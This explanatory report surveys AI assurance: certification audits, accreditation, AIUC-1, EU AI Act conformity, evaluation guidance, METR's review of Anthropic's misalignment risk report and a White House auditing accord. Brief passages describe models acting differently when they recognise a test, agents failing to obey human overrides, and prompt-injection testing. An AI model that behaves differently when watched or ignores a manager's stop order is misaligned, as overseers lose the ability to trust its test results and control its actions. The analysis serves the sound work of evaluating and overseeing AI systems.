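The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the design of the vendor's management system and assess whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2 they check that the system works in practice and that the vendor follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch people work and read records. They see only a sample, and their report must include a disclaimer about this. If the vendor has logged 400 overrides and mishandled 20 of them, an auditor who picks 20 records at random has about a 35% chance of missing every mishandled one.

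A failure to meet a requirement is called a *nonconformity*. Before the certification body can grant a certificate, the vendor must correct any major nonconformity and the certification body must verify the correction. For a minor nonconformity, the vendor needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. The auditors then recommend whether to grant the certificate, but other people at the certification body must decide.

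The certificate lists the organisation and its sites, the version of the standard, the scope, the effective and expiry dates, and the issuing body. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the version of the statement of applicability and a notice that the certificate "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services".

### Surveillance, withdrawal and accreditation

A certification cycle normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a recertification audit in the third. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system.

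Between audits, the vendor has to report changes that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new managers and major process changes. The list is not exhaustive, but it was written for all kinds of management systems and doesn't mention replacing an AI model. A vendor could replace the model in its scheduling system, keep the same procedures, and conclude that it had nothing to report.

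If the vendor seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which is invalid during the suspension. Most suspensions last no more than six months. If the vendor hasn't fixed the problem by the deadline, the body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope, and the vendor must change its advertising to match.

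An accreditation body checks the certification body in turn, following ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. On the NABCB checklist, the certification body writes beside each clause which of its documents meets the requirement, and an assessor marks the entry yes or no and adds comments. An unaccredited body may issue certificates honestly, but a buyer has less reason to trust it.

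Accreditation rules require an auditor to have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year in work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for two years after the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, three audits of information-security systems can count instead. This is a sensible way to start a new profession, but it means that the leader of an accredited team may have far more experience of security than of AI.

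### Certificates, opinions and declarations

Vendors often put several kinds of statement on the same web page, although they cover different things:

| Statement | What it covers | Who makes it | Standards or criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certificate | A named product, process or service | A certification body | ISO/IEC 17065 for the body, plus the requirements for the product |
| Management-system certificate | How an organisation runs its work | A certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 for the body, ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation |
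| SOC 2 report | Controls at a service company | An accounting firm | The trust services criteria of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute |
| Supplier's declaration | Whatever the supplier declares | The supplier | ISO/IEC 17050-1, plus the requirements it names |

A product certificate comes closest to what the hospital wants because it concerns the scheduling system itself. A management-system certificate might show that the vendor has a good procedure for recording and investigating failed overrides, but the vendor could follow that procedure and still have many failures.

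ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains rules meant to keep buyers from confusing management-system certification with product certification. A company may not put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or use its certificate in a way that implies product certification. The certification body must also forbid clients to put the mark on laboratory test reports. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore can't use the mark to make a laboratory's report of the 92% seem more authoritative.

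In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. The company receives a report rather than a certificate, although "SOC 2 certified" is a common phrase. The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to a comment letter published by CPPA, California's privacy regulator. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period. Buyers have to read the report because the opinion may contain qualifications and the tests may have found exceptions. Accountants call this work "attestation", which is confusing because ISO/IEC 17000 also uses the word for certificates and suppliers' declarations.

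A supplier's declaration involves no independent decision, but it can be useful when it names precise requirements and the supplier is legally responsible for its accuracy, as with many declarations under EU product law.

### What a laboratory would have to show

Product certification often relies on laboratory tests. ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited laboratories to validate non-standard methods, methods they developed themselves, and standard methods they have modified or use outside the intended scope. For other standard methods, a laboratory only has to verify that it can achieve the required performance.

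It therefore matters a great deal whether an AI benchmark is a standard method. European Accreditation's *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods*, an answer from the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, limits the term to methods established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. These methods should also be publicly available and indicate their performance characteristics, such as precision.

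Most benchmarks that appear in research papers would not qualify. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) requires laboratories to validate methods from the scientific literature, even those published with performance data. AILuminate is harder to classify. A consortium agreed on it and estimated its grader's error rates, but the grader and half the prompts are confidential, so an accreditation body would have to decide whether the method is public enough.

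*A011*, a guideline from Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, requires laboratories to finish validating an in-house method before they can be accredited for it. A laboratory there couldn't be accredited for the "v0.5 beta" of the oversight test and supply the evidence later.

The Canadian guidance covers all types of testing laboratory. Applied to the oversight test, its main demands would look something like this:

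| Demand | What the laboratory would do |
|---|---|
| State what the method measures and its intended use | Specify, for example, the share of overrides that a scheduling system obeys with one manager on duty |
| Show repeatability and reproducibility | Repeat the test and have another laboratory run it |
| Show accuracy against an independent reference | Compare scores with the results of staged overrides |
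| Use representative materials | Include terse, mistyped and conflicting orders |
| Estimate uncertainty | Allow for prompt wording and differences between laboratories as well as the choice of items |
| Keep records | Store the method, settings, raw answers and calculations |

Uncertainty in the score could change whether the model passes. Using 200 items gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If differences between laboratories add an independent standard deviation of 1.5 points, the combined standard error is √(1.9² + 1.5²), or 2.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 97%. Suppose a certification scheme requires 90%. The model passes if only the score has to reach 90%, but fails if the whole interval has to lie above it. The scheme therefore needs a *decision rule* that specifies how a laboratory accounts for uncertainty when it reports a pass or a fail.

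Showing that a test is accurate would be the expensive part, and guidance differs on whether a laboratory could skip it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's page *Method validation* lists five techniques, including comparisons between laboratories, and recommends using one or a combination of them, so a laboratory could rely on comparisons alone. But five laboratories might all get 92% from the same model without learning whether it stops when a manager tells it to. The Standards Council of Canada requires evidence that results are correct as well as consistent.

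A laboratory could easily satisfy even the Canadian rule by defining what it measures as "agreement with the answer key", because the key would then be the reference for validation. The guidance describes fitness for purpose in terms of criteria that the analyst and the "end-user of the data" agree on. When vendors show a certificate to hospitals, the hospitals are among the end users, but the vendor pays the laboratory, which may consult no one else.

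Evaluators have to decide whether a new model requires them to validate an evaluation again, a question that chemists rarely face. A laboratory doesn't have to revalidate a blood test for every patient, but it does for a new type of sample. INAB, Ireland's accreditation body, gives the example of sample types that the manufacturer's specifications don't include. A small update to a scheduling system can reasonably be treated as another sample of the same type. If an update makes a model act through software tools instead of answering questions, the old evidence probably no longer applies. An accreditation body would need a rule for the cases in between, which are the most common ones for AI.

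### Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification against ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the American body ANAB, issued the certificate. The market was very new. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that also certifies AI management systems, ANAB had granted its first accreditation for this standard only in September 2024.

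The certification covers Anthropic's "AI management system". In its announcement, the company lists policies for designing and deploying AI, testing and monitoring, openness towards users, and assigned responsibilities. Testing is listed because it is a process an organisation has to manage. An auditor can check that the company has a testing procedure, that staff follow it, and that managers act on the results.

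ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a score that a model must reach, so a Claude model's poor result on a safety test would not by itself break the standard's requirements. It could be a nonconformity, however, if the company failed to run a test that its policy calls for or failed to deal with a bad result. A certificate for the company's management therefore can't show whether a particular Claude model would obey an override in an operating-theatre schedule.

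A buyer also needs to know the certification's exact scope, meaning the activities, products and sites it covers. The certificate should list these, and Anthropic offers its certificate through its online Trust Center. Schellman issued the original certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 came out later in 2025, so it did not yet have to include the notice about product labelling.

The certification still appears to be in force. In July 2026 Anthropic listed it among the credentials for its commercial products, alongside an information-security certificate and SOC 2 Type I and II reports. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an industry register entry created or renewed on 21 October 2025, was still online on 1 December 2026 but gives no expiry date. Certification usually lasts three years, so the first one would run until about January 2028.

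Checking with the issuer is better than relying on either listing. According to Schellman's *ISO Business Policy*, the company marks suspensions in its public directory, and anyone can search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company, certificate number or standard. A hospital should check the directory on the day it signs a contract, because a vendor's web page may be out of date.

Companies sometimes describe these certificates as if they covered more than they do. IBM, which also obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certification from Schellman, wrote that the certification "validates that IBM Granite aligns with internationally recognized best practices". IBM mentions its management processes later in the same sentence, but a hurried buyer could easily read it as an assessment of Granite, IBM's family of language models.

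### AIUC-1 and the pairing with SOC 2

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. It comes closer to answering the hospital's question because certification includes tests of what an agent does. In August 2026, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certification for aIQ Capture, an agent platform it had developed. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests for problems such as hallucinations and *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads.

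The strength of the evidence from 900 tests depends on how they are divided among kinds of problem. By the Wilson formula used earlier, 900 tests of one kind without a failure would support a success rate of at least 99.6%. If the 900 were spread evenly over 30 kinds, each would have 30 tests, and a perfect result would support a rate of at least 89% for each kind. Both figures assume that the tests resemble what happens in use.

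According to *axigetik*, an AWS Marketplace sales listing for AIUC-1 support services, technical testing takes place at least quarterly, and auditors review operational controls once a year. For products that change quickly, quarterly tests are better than yearly ones. A vendor that updates its agent every week would still release about a dozen versions between quarterly tests, but it would release about fifty between yearly ones.

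Sensiba reports that AIUC updates the AIUC-1 standard every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents, a pace an ISO committee could hardly match. The drawback is that two certificates issued nine months apart may rest on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know the version of the standard as well as the date of the latest test.

arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality website, cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative of one small company, AIUC. The company writes the requirements and, in a partnership that Schellman described, also carries out the technical evaluations, while Schellman does the audits. Separate auditors reduce the resulting conflict of interest, but they don't provide independent evidence that AIUC chose the right tests.

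Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had become a fully accredited assessor for AIUC-1. This accreditation is separate from its ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer should ask who accredited an assessor and for which standard.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a Professions Cloud guide for accounting firms, describes it as a combined assurance for agents.

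The combination makes sense because a SOC 2 report can cover who has access to a hospital's data, which a test of an agent's answers would miss, while AIUC-1 tests can detect an agent that reveals that data in response to a cleverly worded request. But "comprehensive" overstates the coverage, since the result still depends on which controls, tests and product versions are in scope. A buyer should check that the report and the certificate cover the same system. The SOC 2 criteria may also change soon. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reported that a draft revision was due later in October, with comments open until 15 January 2027.

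### Conformity under the EU AI Act

EU law uses conformity assessment more narrowly, to show that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements of the AI Act. The two main kinds of high-risk system are those that serve a sensitive use on the Act's list, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and those that are safety components of products that already need an outside check under EU safety law. A program that only schedules operating theatres may not be high-risk, in which case the "Article 14" label on the 92% refers to a duty that doesn't apply to the vendor.

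For most of the sensitive uses, the provider does the assessment itself: it checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. A "conformity assessment" mentioned in a vendor's brochure may therefore have involved no outside examiner. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, depending partly on whether the provider has applied the relevant standards. AI in regulated products generally goes through the procedure for the product. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment.

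*Harmonised standards* make the Act's general wording easier to apply. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to the accepted ones in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows an accepted standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge this presumption with evidence. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by other means that its system complies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself create this presumption.

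No benchmark score confers conformity with the AI Act. A score can be part of the technical documentation, and the Act calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. If a future harmonised standard required a particular test, the provider would have to pass it under the standard's conditions and meet all the other requirements. The presumption of conformity would still come from following the standard. COMPL-AI's scores have no such status, as its developers acknowledge in their footnote.

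The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). If a seller describes a system as "certified under the high-risk rules" in 2026, this can mean at most that the system has been prepared for those rules.

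Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the scheduling system, have duties under the Act but don't need a CE mark or a certificate from a notified body. They can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, to demonstrate compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers that don't follow it can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate means. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

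The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a provider that has signed the Code must identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and submit a report. Methods for the analysis include standardised benchmarks, adversarial tests, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. The provider must also set risk tiers in advance and leave a safety margin in case the tests do not reveal everything the model can do.

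A high benchmark score therefore isn't enough to show compliance, even under the Code. The provider has to connect the score to a risk scenario and combine it with other evidence, and popular benchmarks contain almost no questions about some of the risks, as the earlier count showed. Following the Code doesn't guarantee compliance with the law either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signing up to the copyright chapter does not replace compliance with copyright law, which the courts interpret.

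### Narrow scopes, paying clients and wrong requirements

A vendor can obtain a valid certificate for a small part of its business and display it beside everything it sells. ISO/IEC 42006 counters this by requiring the certificate's scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It also requires the vendor's risk assessment to cover connections to outside services, such as a language model that another company runs. If a buyer asks, the certification body must disclose the certificate's status and scope, except in unusual cases. But the detailed audit report normally stays confidential, so buyers don't learn what the auditors found.

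The client chooses and pays the certification body, so a strict body may lose business to a lenient one. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even under another name. Auditors may point out a problem but may not recommend a specific solution, since they would later be judging their own advice. The body also has to show that its sources of income don't compromise its impartiality.

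These rules are better at preventing auditors from auditing their own work than at stopping them from wanting to keep a client. Accreditation helps because a certification body that is too lenient risks losing the status that makes its certificates valuable, but only if somebody notices the leniency. Schellman has an independent impartiality committee, and staff from outside the audit team consider appeals, but it doesn't publish complaints about itself or its clients unless a court requires it. Confidentiality protects companies from unfounded accusations but makes it hard for outsiders to compare how strict certification bodies are.

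In *Schellman CEO*, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), similarly argued for stronger rules when commenting on a White House accord that calls for outside assessments of AI companies. She warned that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system, and said that an evaluator who helped design the controls deserves scrutiny. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews. Schellman sells accredited assessments and would benefit from such rules, as the article discloses. The advice is still sound, but requirements that only large firms can afford to meet would reduce competition among assessors. NTIA records a related concern that mandatory certification before release could favour established AI developers.

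The hardest weakness to correct is a wrong requirement, like the 90% score on a multiple-choice oversight test in the earlier example. Every check in the chain compares something with a written requirement, so the auditors, the decision-maker and the accreditation body can all do their jobs well while hospitals buy systems that don't stop.

Public consultation can catch a mistake in a requirement before it becomes a rule, and regular revision can correct it afterwards. The AICPA is consulting on its criteria, and AIUC revises its standard every quarter. The people who write a requirement should have to publish evidence that meeting it leads to the result they want, since a laboratory that develops its own method has to provide equivalent evidence.

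If a manager at the hospital can't stop the schedule, the hospital can complain to the certification body, though this is slower. The body must consider whether the vendor's management system is effective, and it may order a short-notice audit. If the auditors find that the vendor's staff ignored earlier reports, the body can suspend the certificate. If the vendor met every requirement, the certificate remains valid, and the hospital will have to take its complaint to whoever writes the standard.

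## Where AI assurance bodies draw the lines

Accreditation bodies oversee certification bodies. Most other organisations that test AI systems, or advise on testing, have no such oversight, so buyers have to judge for themselves how far to trust their statements. It helps to ask what an organisation examines, what it declines to promise, who checks its work and what a developer may claim afterwards.

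AI assurance bodies differ widely in where they draw the lines. NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted two guides to evaluating AI, and a network of government AI institutes has published its own advice. Singapore offers a testing framework called AI Verify. The UK is trying to build a profession of AI assurers, people who check AI systems for others. MLCommons plans a risk label based on its benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed a developer's argument that its models pose little risk. Six AI companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors.

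| Body or programme | What it examines | What a developer may claim | What it leaves out or disclaims | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's drafts | Methods of evaluation | "We followed the draft" | Any list of tests that every system must pass | The public, through comments |
| Network of AI institutes | Automated tests, mostly of capabilities | "We followed the advice" | How to interpret results | Its own members |
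| AI Verify | A company's documents and some technical tests | "We ran these tests and got these results" | Any guarantee of safety | The company itself, unless it hires a tester |
| UK roadmap | The people who provide assurance | Nothing yet about a product | Certification of test methods, for now | A planned professional scheme |
| MLCommons' risk label | Results on its own benchmarks | A risk rating, once the label exists | Any guarantee of safety | No outside body named |
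| METR's review | A developer's case that risk is low | "An outsider agreed with this conclusion" | Confidence that its methods would detect a higher risk | Readers of its published reasoning |
| White House accord | Six companies' safety controls | "We have hired an auditor" | A date for finishing the audit | Each company's board committee |

### What the measurement bodies advise

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for third-party evaluators, the firms and institutes that test other people's models. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since shifted its focus to the science of measurement.

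An evaluator who follows the guide first writes down the purpose of the evaluation, then defines the construct and explains why the chosen test measures it. When using an existing benchmark, the evaluator should read some of the items and record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, predicts an outcome of interest, or is only conceptually related to the objective. The invented oversight test is only conceptually related to what happens when a manager overrides a schedule. The network asks for evidence of such a relationship from use cases, threat models and subject experts, who in this example would be the people who run operating theatres.

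The network also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour things a machine can score, which risks "privileging proxy measures over the construct of genuine interest". The developer of the oversight test may have chosen multiple-choice questions for this reason, since a script can compare an answer with a key but can't easily judge how a system behaves during a busy shift. The network advises evaluators to justify any decision to automate, and to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It considers automated evaluations particularly useful as a baseline or for screening, alongside regular human review.

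*Capability elicitation* means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score has the same problem as the developer who ran 20 versions of a model and published the highest result. The network therefore recommends splitting the items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

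This protects against inflated scores but makes the result less precise. With 200 items, the evaluator might use 5 for experiments, 145 for tuning and 50 for the result. If the model matches the key on 46 of the 50, it scores 92%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 81% to 97%. The evaluator could no longer say with confidence that the model is better than one that scores 85%. In a footnote, the network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set usually matters more. A small benchmark probably needs new items for the final score.

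The summary statistic can matter just as much. The network suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Suppose 20 of the 200 oversight items involve conflicting orders from two managers, and 10 of the model's 16 wrong answers are among them. Its average is still 92%, but it fails half the items where managers disagree. The rule for scoring repeated attempts also matters. If a system obeys each override with an independent probability of 90%, an evaluator could honestly report that it will obey at least one of five 99.999% of the time, or that it will obey all five only 59% of the time, which is the figure the hospital needs.

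Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The network asks evaluators to report any case where a model mentions being evaluated, but cautions that a model may notice without mentioning it. This is a serious difficulty for any test of oversight, because a model can easily recognise 200 scenarios about people pressing stop buttons as a test.

The same model can perform worse when a different company runs it, for example because that company has compressed it to save money. The network tells evaluators to use the exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones. This check seems too weak, because the set may contain only five items. That is enough to detect a model that produces nonsense, but too few to detect a 12-point drop in success rate. A model with a true success rate of 92% will get at least one of five wrong about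 a third of the time, and a degraded version with a rate of 80% will get all five right about a third of the time.

The guide's scope matters more to a buyer than any single recommendation. It doesn't cover interpreting results, building new evaluations, testing agents, or *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Whether a scheduling system defers to a manager is a question about an agent's propensity, so the guide excludes it on both counts. A vendor could follow all the advice, write "tested according to international best practice" beside the 92%, and still have no support for the claim the hospital cares about.

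Following good measurement practice can nevertheless have legal significance. The network points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, an evaluation is internally valid if its result comes from what the evaluator meant to test and not from a fault in the test, and externally valid if the result holds under real conditions. The requirement applies only to signatories whose models pose systemic risk. They must provide evidence about the evaluation itself, which few benchmark mappings include.

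### NIST's two drafts

The network based its guide on NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations in more detail, and refers readers to it for help with choosing objectives, matching tests to tasks and evaluating agents. It cites the initial public draft, so a vendor who claims to "meet" that document is claiming to have followed advice that NIST can still change. Neither the draft nor the network's guide provides certification.

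NIST's other draft, AI 200-2, is called TEVV-Athlon, after the abbreviation for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026) describes its four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. An organisation first sets out and organises its objectives. It then defines what to measure and constructs the evaluation, applies it and takes the measurements, and finally brings the results together and questions them. This is close to the procedure for a validated evaluation, because the organisation starts with a decision and ends by examining how far the evidence supports it.

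The draft contains no standard list of tests for every AI system because NIST considers systems and their uses too varied. It warns that a measure can stop being a good one when people make it a target (Goodhart's law), and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions. Marks, a consultant who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, worries that companies will turn even this framework into a checklist and announce that a system has "passed TEVV". He would rather ask what an evaluation was meant to find out, why the evaluators chose those measurements, what they didn't test, and which assumptions affected the results.

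Marks considers the framework's flexibility part of its value, and he is probably right for a hospital testing its own system. But flexibility is a drawback when vendors choose the objectives. One vendor might test how its system handles a single clear order, while another tests conflicting orders during an emergency. Even if both followed the four stages carefully, the hospital would have no fair way to compare them. A regulator has the same problem, because it needs comparable evidence from different companies. Some common tests would help, even if they covered only part of what each buyer needs to know.

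### Singapore: tests without a pass mark

AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, combines software for technical tests with a list of process checks. The technical tests cover properties such as fairness and robustness. For the process checks, which include human oversight, a company collects documents showing that it has taken certain steps. A vendor could therefore complete the oversight part by documenting who may stop its scheduling system and how, without anyone pressing the stop control.

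AI Verify sets no ethical standards and has no pass mark. Companies use it to support their own claims, and its developers warn that a test doesn't guarantee that a system is completely safe or free from risk or bias. An AI Verify report is therefore more like a structured declaration by the supplier than a certificate. Because a company can run the software itself, a buyer should ask whether an outside tester did the work and whether the report includes every test the company ran.

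Singapore is cautious about what a result means but has made testing easy. Its Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models, comes with many public benchmarks already installed. The network mentions this in its advice to evaluators on where to look. A shared toolkit reduces programming mistakes, but it is tempting to pick a benchmark because it is already installed, so evaluators still need to check each one against the intended use.

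### The UK: qualify the people first

The UK government has focused on the people who carry out AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent firms made up only a small part of the market. The department thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the government removed the barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

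According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, the department considered three ways to improve quality in this market:

- certify or register individual professionals,
- certify the processes that assurers use,
- accredit assurance firms.

The UK government chose to begin with individual practitioners. It promised a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession, a framework of the skills practitioners need, and an innovation fund for new assurance methods. Tech Monitor reported that the consortium would also write a voluntary code of ethics, and that a professional certification scheme should follow in time.

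Certifying processes would have come closest to deciding whether a test is any good, because someone would have had to examine the method and judge whether it works. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, explains that such certification verifies the quality of a specific process, such as a bias audit or a risk assessment. Tech Monitor reported that the government saw the value of this but rejected it in the short term as too complex, lengthy and expensive. The government also judged that accrediting assurance firms wasn't viable yet.

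This order makes sense if methods change faster than a committee can certify them. A competent assurer should notice that 200 multiple-choice questions can't show how a scheduling system behaves, whereas a certified procedure might encourage people to run the questions without thinking. But even a qualified assurer can't run a validated test of human oversight if nobody has built one. ICAEW notes that training providers would first have to develop the qualifications, and that rapid changes in AI may leave gaps in what they cover. For similar reasons, the government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body.

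UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. This is consistent with the roadmap, because UKAS can apply existing international rules for management-system certification, while no equivalent rules have been written for firms that test how models behave. British buyers may therefore find accredited certification of a vendor's AI management before they find an accredited assessment of how its AI behaves.

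By June 2026 the consortium had formed. The trade association techUK announced in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that it would lead the industry advisory group. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on qualifications, and the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute handle innovation and measurement. Including the country's measurement laboratory is a good sign because it has long experience with the questions about uncertainty and comparability that AI testing raises.

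techUK also reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence, insurers take it into account, and procurement teams have begun to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. Its members would gain from a larger market, so it may overstate the demand. If it is right, customers are already paying for work whose quality the UK has no agreed way to judge, and the professional scheme will arrive after many of the contracts. The plan also faces political uncertainty. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, and the official page now carries a notice that it dates from that government.

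### MLCommons' risk label

MLCommons is more optimistic about what tests can already support. In February 2026, it announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and others. The program offers developers practice tests and official tests on private benchmarks. MLCommons also plans versions for particular regions, languages and industries, and intends to turn benchmark results into a "risk label" for managers and other non-specialists.

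MLCommons argues that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 set requirements for procedures and governance but don't specify which measurements would show whether a model's risk stays acceptable. Anthropic's certificate illustrates this gap, and a common set of controlled tests would help to fill it.

The label would fall between a benchmark score and a certificate. Like a certificate, it would come from an organisation other than the developer and be short enough for a procurement file. But a certificate records that something meets written requirements, whereas a label that turns scores into a rating only has to report how well a system performed. If MLCommons set a required level for a stated use, reviewed the evidence and decided whether each system met that level, the label would be close to certification in the ISO sense. It would then need the other things that make a certificate worth checking,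 such as an expiry date and rules for withdrawal. The announcement contains no such rules and names no outside body to check MLCommons' decisions.

MLCommons hopes the label will support corporate governance, purchasing decisions and alignment with standards. These uses need different evidence. A board may want to know whether a company's models are improving, which a benchmark can show fairly well. The hospital wants to know about one system in one setting, and a rating for harmful answers in chat doesn't show whether managers can stop the schedule. The label is intended for non-specialists, who are the least likely to look up what it covers.

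The announcement also invites organisations to begin referring to AILuminate benchmarks and risk labels when they assess vendors, although it says the programme only "aims" to create the label. It promises that the benchmarks and specifications will keep changing. This is sensible for the tests, but buyers will need to know which version each label is based on, as with AIUC-1 certificates.

Google and Microsoft develop the kind of AI systems that the label would rate, and KPMG sells services to companies that use them. For this reason, MLCommons should publish who decides on the pass levels and how they handle conflicts of interest. Disclosure matters more because outsiders can't inspect the secret prompts. The companies' involvement isn't evidence of bias, and a consortium without developers might design tests that nobody could run.

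### METR's two judgements

Saying only that an auditor agreed with a claim can be misleading. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

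The two judgements are consistent because they are about different questions. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. An evaluator can believe that a model would do little damage without knowing what it would try to do. Similarly, a hospital with poor evidence that its scheduling system obeys overrides could still reasonably conclude that the system is low-risk if it can only suggest changes, which a manager then enters by hand.

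A conclusion holds only as long as the reasons for it do. The hospital's old argument fails as soon as it allows the system to change the schedule directly, even though no test result has changed. Likewise, the grounds for METR's agreement would weaken as Anthropic's models became more capable. A reader who remembers only that an independent evaluator found the risk low might apply that finding to a later model for which nobody has made the argument.

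METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Such a doubt seriously weakens any safety test, because a reassuring result means little unless a worrying one was possible. A missed risk would be like a bad system passing the hospital's hypothetical test, except that METR had no table of later failures to show how often this happens.

METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version of the report. Had METR seen only that version, it would presumably have been too reassured. Outside evaluators therefore need access to confidential material. But readers can't check the withheld examples, so they must trust METR's account of them. No accreditation body vouches for that account as one would for a certificate, and METR's authority depends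 on its record and on how clearly it explains its reasoning.

This review is more informative than a grade. The label "low risk" would have accurately described METR's best guess but left out nearly everything a regulator needed to know.

### The White House accord

The United States has turned to outside auditors without first deciding what they should examine. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump and the heads of six AI companies agreed on 29 September 2026 to what the White House calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which Duball lists under the name of its AI business, xAI. The accord has four points and relies on self-regulation.

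*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less respectfully as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The name of the government's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, dates from the same day, when Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

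The accord itself contained no dates. After a meeting with the task force, the White House published a timetable on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set out in full:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
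| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

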